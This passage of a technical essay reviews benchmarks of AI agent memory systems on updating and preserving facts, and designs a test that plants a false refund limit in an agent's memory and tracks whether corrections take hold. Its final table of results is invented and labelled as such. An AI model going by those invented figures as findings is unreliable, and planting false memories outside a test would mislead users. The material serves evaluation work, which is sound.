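Suppose the shop's owner corrects the refund limit, asks the agent what the limit is, and gets the answer "$200". This answer doesn't show whether the false $500 limit is out of use. The agent would give the same answer if the correction outranked the $500 entry only for this question, or if the rule "approve refunds under $500" were still adding the false limit to new summaries.

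In *LEDGER* (2026), a model with the whole history in its context answered 82.1% of questions correctly, but the evidence was free of wrong values for only 21.9% of them. The second figure is expected to be low because a full history contains old values. Still, the results show that a model can answer correctly when its context includes a wrong value, and it may not choose correctly next time.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a direct audit of the memory store in HERMES, the agent program that writes to memory freely. The store still held outdated values after a revision in 27 to 47% of cases. An audit can't show whether those values affect the agent's decisions, so a test needs to check both the store and the decisions.

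Popular benchmarks omit much of this. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) points out that LongMemEval fills its histories with conversations chosen to avoid conflicting information. LongMemEval does include questions about facts that have changed, but otherwise a high score is little evidence that an agent avoids false memories.

### MemProbe: updating and preserving

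Ding and Wu designed MemProbe, released in September 2026, to separate systems that change their memories too readily from those that don't change them readily enough. It consists of 56 test histories, which they call episodes, with 224 questions in all. Each history establishes a fact, surrounds it with ordinary conversation, introduces a change or a challenge, and ends with questions. The histories follow four designs from memory psychology, with 14 histories each:

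- **Interference:** a valid update and a similar distractor compete with the original fact.
- **Misinformation:** a conflicting value comes from a source that may be unreliable, such as a rumour or an outdated tool result.
- **Consolidation strength:** the fact has more or less support before weak or strong evidence challenges it.
- **Reconsolidation window:** the conversation brings up the old memory before new evidence arrives.

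Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, and one model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered the questions from whatever each system retrieved. Plasticity, P, is the percentage of questions answered correctly in histories where the system should accept an update. Stability, S, is the percentage answered correctly where it should keep what it had. Their harmonic mean combines them:

balance = 2PS / (P + S)

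A-MEM's balance, the harmonic mean of its stability and plasticity, is 2 × 91.1 × 85.7 / (91.1 + 85.7) ≈ 88.3, almost the same as the ordinary average. The two means differ more when the scores are far apart. A system with a stability of 100 and a plasticity of 10 would have an average of 55 but a balance of only 18.

The table includes two systems not described earlier. Cognee combines a graph with similarity search, and MemoryOS moves memories between short-, medium- and long-term stores. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the last two count wrong answers to questions about a source.

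| System | Plasticity | Stability | Balance | Source fidelity | Source missing | Source misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 64.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 64.5 | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 46.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 41.9 | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 33.9 | 13 | 9 |
| mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 37.5 | 17.7 | 20 | 7 |

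A-MEM did well at both updating and preserving, and mem0 did badly at both. Mem0's plasticity was 28.6%, but this measure counts every question about an updated history, including questions about the earlier value and about who reported the change. Mem0 could have lost points because it never extracted the fact, so the score doesn't show that it kept the old value in the other 71.4% of cases.

Systems with similar overall scores can fail in different ways. LangMem answered 65.2% of all questions correctly and Graphiti 62.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Graphiti correctly answered 96.4% of questions about the previous value of a changed fact, compared with 67.9% for LangMem, while LangMem did better on the current value (80.4% against 66.1%). A shop would mainly need the current refund limit to pay a customer and the previous one to audit last month's payments.

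Source fidelity covers questions about where a value came from and about the status of conflicting values. Given the complete history, the same model scored only 66.1%, so A-MEM and Cognee were close to the best this model could do. Ding and Wu also checked the wrong answers about sources by hand. With every system, six to nine errors came from the model misreading a source it was given. The large differences between systems came from sources missing from what the model saw, which happened once with Cognee and 20 times with mem0.

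Ding and Wu attribute the missing sources to storage, but they checked only what each system retrieved. Graphiti stores whole episodes but returns only the facts drawn from them, so some of its 11 missing sources may still be in the store. This matters for repair because an owner can look up a missing source only if the system saved it.

### Why MemProbe can't show a recall window

MemProbe's fourth design is named after reconsolidation, but its results don't show whether recall makes an agent's memory easier to change. According to the paper's appendix, the specification for each history records whether the conversation brought up the old memory. However, the results give each system a single score for all 14 histories, such as 89.3% for A-MEM and 44.6% for mem0, without comparing recalled memories with unrecalled ones.

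Without that comparison, the scores can't show a recall window. Comparing the fourth design with the other three doesn't help, because the designs differ in more than recall. Scores on the four designs also correlate at 0.85 or more across the six systems, which Ding and Wu interpret as a sign of general competence.

Fourteen histories would be a small sample even with the right comparison. Each history accounts for about seven percentage points of the score, and several questions about the same history are not independent tests. Ding and Wu also built a second set of 40 histories with new kinds of facts. On this set, A-MEM again ranked first (95.5%) and mem0 last (42.8%), but MemoryOS moved from fifth to third. The top and bottom of the ranking therefore look more reliable than the middle.

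Recall during conversation poses another difficulty because when somebody mentions an old fact, the agent both retrieves it and receives a new message to store. If the fact then becomes harder to correct, the extra copy could be the reason, rather than the retrieval.

### Separating recall from writing

In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retrieving an error from the effect of storing it again. They gave four memory systems, including A-MEM, mem0 and LangMem, a wrong answer to each of 190 questions. In the first condition, the systems only stored the wrong answer. In the second, they also retrieved it six times without writing anything to memory. In the third, they retrieved it six times and stored another copy each time. The systems then received the same verified correction in all three conditions.

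The wrong answer never came back after the correction if the systems had only read it or had not retrieved it at all, and 98.4% of final answers were right in both cases. When the systems also wrote copies of the wrong answer as they retrieved it, it came back in 19.5 to 23.2% of cases, and accuracy fell to between 64.2 and 68.4%.

The researchers also measured how much of the retrieved list the wrong answer and its copies occupied. Each place in the list has a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1), so the top place counts most. A wrong answer that holds only the first of four places scores 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43) ≈ 0.39. The full measure also accounts for how closely each entry resembles the original wrong answer. The copies raised the score to 0.93. The correction reduced it to about 0.70, but the copies kept their advantage after the copying stopped, with the score staying between 0.65 and 0.69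 through 30 more queries that wrote nothing.

This test is the closest thing to a recalled-versus-unrecalled comparison for agents, but it is artificial. The researchers scripted the copies and took the wrong answers from other questions. For example, the planted answer to whether a woman was religious was "Pomodoro technique", a time-management method. A plausible error might do more damage. Three of the four systems also had identical scores at all 30 queries, which suggests that the test bypassed most of their differences.

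These stores don't change when read, so it is unsurprising that reading had no effect on them. A system such as REALM, which adjusts its links after each question, might behave differently. Li and colleagues also didn't vary how soon the correction followed recall, so their experiment couldn't detect a window.

### Outdated facts and false contradictions

The wording of a test's questions can affect the result as much as what the agent has stored. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 conflicts in which new information implies, but does not state, that an old memory is now wrong. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg months later. Each conflict has three test prompts, which in this example are a direct question about whether the user still cycles, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and a request for a plan for this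 week's commute.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When the old and new information concerned the same fact, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, 71% of those that required it to act on the change, and only 30% of those that assumed the old fact still held. Newer models may well do better, but the gaps show that a direct question can miss errors that the other two kinds of request reveal. For the refund agent, the three requests might be "Is the limit still $500?", "A customer wants $450 back" and "Since the limit is $500, please approve this $450 refund".

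Chao and colleagues also examined the inner workings of LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new information arrived, the system recalled the matching old entry among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. LightMem therefore usually failed to detect the conflict even when it had recalled the old entry.

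A-MEM scored 5.1% on STALE and 88.4% on MemProbe. The conflicts in STALE are harder to spot, and the memory systems tested on it ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model that scored only 8.7% when it read the history directly. Both A-MEM scores depend on the questions and the model as well as on A-MEM itself.

An agent also has to resist false corrections. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested true updates, false claims that contradict a stable fact, and preferences that hold only under certain conditions. It simulated 12 users with about 52 sessions each on average. LangMem was the best of six systems on true updates, at 49.7%, but it answered only 19.4% correctly after a false contradiction. MemOS was the best system on false contradictions, at 43.8%.

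Tao and colleagues checked separately whether the right memory was among the top three that each system retrieved. For true updates, LangMem retrieved it 78.4% of the time, which means that many of its wrong answers came from failing to use a memory it had retrieved. All six systems did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated the conflicting statements than when 5 to 10 sessions did.

In MemConflict's false contradictions, the true value always comes first. A system that always kept the first value it received would get every one of them right, but would also keep every false value that arrived before the true one. Testing an error like the $500 limit requires the opposite order, with the false value stored first and the correction arriving later.

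### Planting an error

None of these tests follows a false memory from planting, through correction, to further consolidation. A team could do that with its own agent.

It should use invented facts, such as the refund limits of fictional shops, so that the model can't know the answer from its training. The program saves a copy of the memory store, plants the false limit in one message, and then varies what happens before the correction:

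| What varies | Possible levels | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the error | 1 or 40 later sessions | Consolidation passes and recalls |
| Repetitions | 1 or 4 messages from the same person | Total number of messages |
| Consolidation passes | 0, 1 or 10 | Episodes available |
| Recalls | None, 6 that only read, or 6 that also write | Number of model calls |

Testing every combination would take 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. The team could start with seven by choosing a baseline and changing one thing at a time, then combine the changes that had the largest effects. The number of passes is worth including because Zhang and colleagues found that memories got worse as a model kept rewriting them. Text doesn't decay with age, so an old entry behaves differently only because other entries compete with it or because the system has rules about dates. The team may therefore want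 to vary the dates and the number of later sessions separately.

The correction should come from a source with authority, such as the manager. It should arrive in the same session as the error in some runs and much later in others. In Kwon's tests, mem0 and LangMem handled same-session corrections well.

Testing for a recall window requires four groups: recalled or not, with the correction arriving either at once or after a delay. Agents in the unrecalled groups should look up an unrelated entry instead, so that they do the same amount of work. If C is the percentage of runs in which the correction succeeds, then:

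window effect = (C recalled, at once − C unrecalled, at once) − (C recalled, delayed − C unrecalled, delayed)

Suppose immediate corrections succeed in 80% of runs with recall and 60% without it, while delayed corrections succeed in 62% with recall and 60% without it. The window effect is the difference between the two gains from recall, 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. If recall helped equally at both times, the effect would be zero, which would mean that recall was useful but opened no window.

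### What to check after the correction

The team should run each check on a fresh copy of the store. Asking about the limit makes the agent recall it, and if the agent saves its reply, the test changes the memory it is measuring.

1. **The answer.** Ask for the limit directly, make a request that assumes the false limit, and give the agent a $450 refund to handle. Include a valid $150 refund as well, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise pass.
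2. **The stored entry.** Search the store for the false limit in any wording, and note whether ordinary retrieval can still return it. An archived copy marked "never true" is not a failure.
3. **Derived entries.** Follow provenance links from the planted message, then search the rest of the store too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that when the sources attached to a memory didn't fully support it, a wider search of the history found support in about 60% of cases. Recorded links can therefore miss part of a memory's origin.
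4. **Relapse.** Run more consolidation on ordinary sessions that don't mention the limit, and repeat the other checks after each pass. Some of these should use a new setting or wording, since an extinguished fear can return when an animal changes places.

The team should record "says $200", "says $500" and "doesn't know" as separate results, because a false claim can vanish without being corrected, as it did in the example from Choi and colleagues.

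If an answer is wrong, the team still has to find out why. It can remove a suspect derived entry from a copy of the store and repeat the request, much as Chae and colleagues did with outdated conclusions. It can also show the model only the correct entry and see whether the error persists. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, found that a model sometimes invented an answer even when the right one was in its context, and cleaning the store won't fix that. *HaluMem* (2025) locates errors by scoring extraction, updating and question answering separately, and the team can do the same.

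### Controls and an invented set of results

One group of agents should never receive the error, to show how often agents make the same mistake without it. Another group should start with a true limit and go through the same consolidation with no correction, to show how often consolidation damages true memories. A third group should start with a true limit and receive a false correction.

The test must give the agent some way to tell true corrections from false ones. If both come from the manager in the same words, no memory system could pass. A false correction could instead come from a colleague who is guessing, while the manual still gives the true limit. But false corrections shouldn't always sound hesitant, or the test will reward agents for spotting hesitation instead of checking the source.

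All figures in this table are invented. Each row represents 100 runs, and every column counts failures. The last column counts the runs in which the agent at first both stated the limit and handled the refund correctly, but failed after five more consolidation passes.

| Condition | Wrong limit stated | Wrong refund decision | False entry in use | False derived entry in use | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
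| No error planted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 99 |
| Error corrected before consolidation | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 95 |
| Error corrected after 10 passes | 3 | 31 | 4 | 46 | 14 of 69 |
| Same, plus 6 recalls that only read | 3 | 30 | 4 | 45 | 13 of 70 |
| Same, plus 6 recalls that also write | 15 | 48 | 5 | 72 | 19 of 52 |
| True limit, 10 passes, no correction | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 of 94 |
| True limit, 10 passes, false correction | 24 | 33 | 27 | 35 | 9 of 67 |

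The agent made the wrong refund decision in 31% of runs when the correction came after ten passes, but a team that only asked it for the limit would think the correction had worked in 97%. A false derived entry was in use in 46 runs, so in at least 15 of them it hadn't yet caused a wrong decision, which would help explain the relapses. Recalls that also wrote to memory made the error much harder to remove, while read-only recalls made no real difference. The agent also made 6 wrong decisions after ten passes when the limit was true from the start, so the planted error may not have caused all 31.

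The last row matters when the team tries to improve the agent. Suppose a change makes the agent accept corrections more readily, so that wrong decisions after a true correction fall from 31 to 10, but those after a false correction rise from 33 to 60. If a fraction f of the corrections it receives are false, the change helps only when 21(1 − f) > 27f, or f is below about 44%. Li and colleagues observed a similar drawback in their method for suppressing old answers, which raised accuracy when corrections were reliable but lowered it from 37.8% to 21.2% when they were missing or unreliable.

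The number of runs limits what a clean result can prove. If none of 14 runs relapses, the true relapse rate could still be as high as 19%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing 14 clean runs (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). With 100 clean runs, the upper bound falls to about 3%. The runs also need to cover many different facts, since 100 repetitions with one refund limit would mostly measure how the agent handles that limit.
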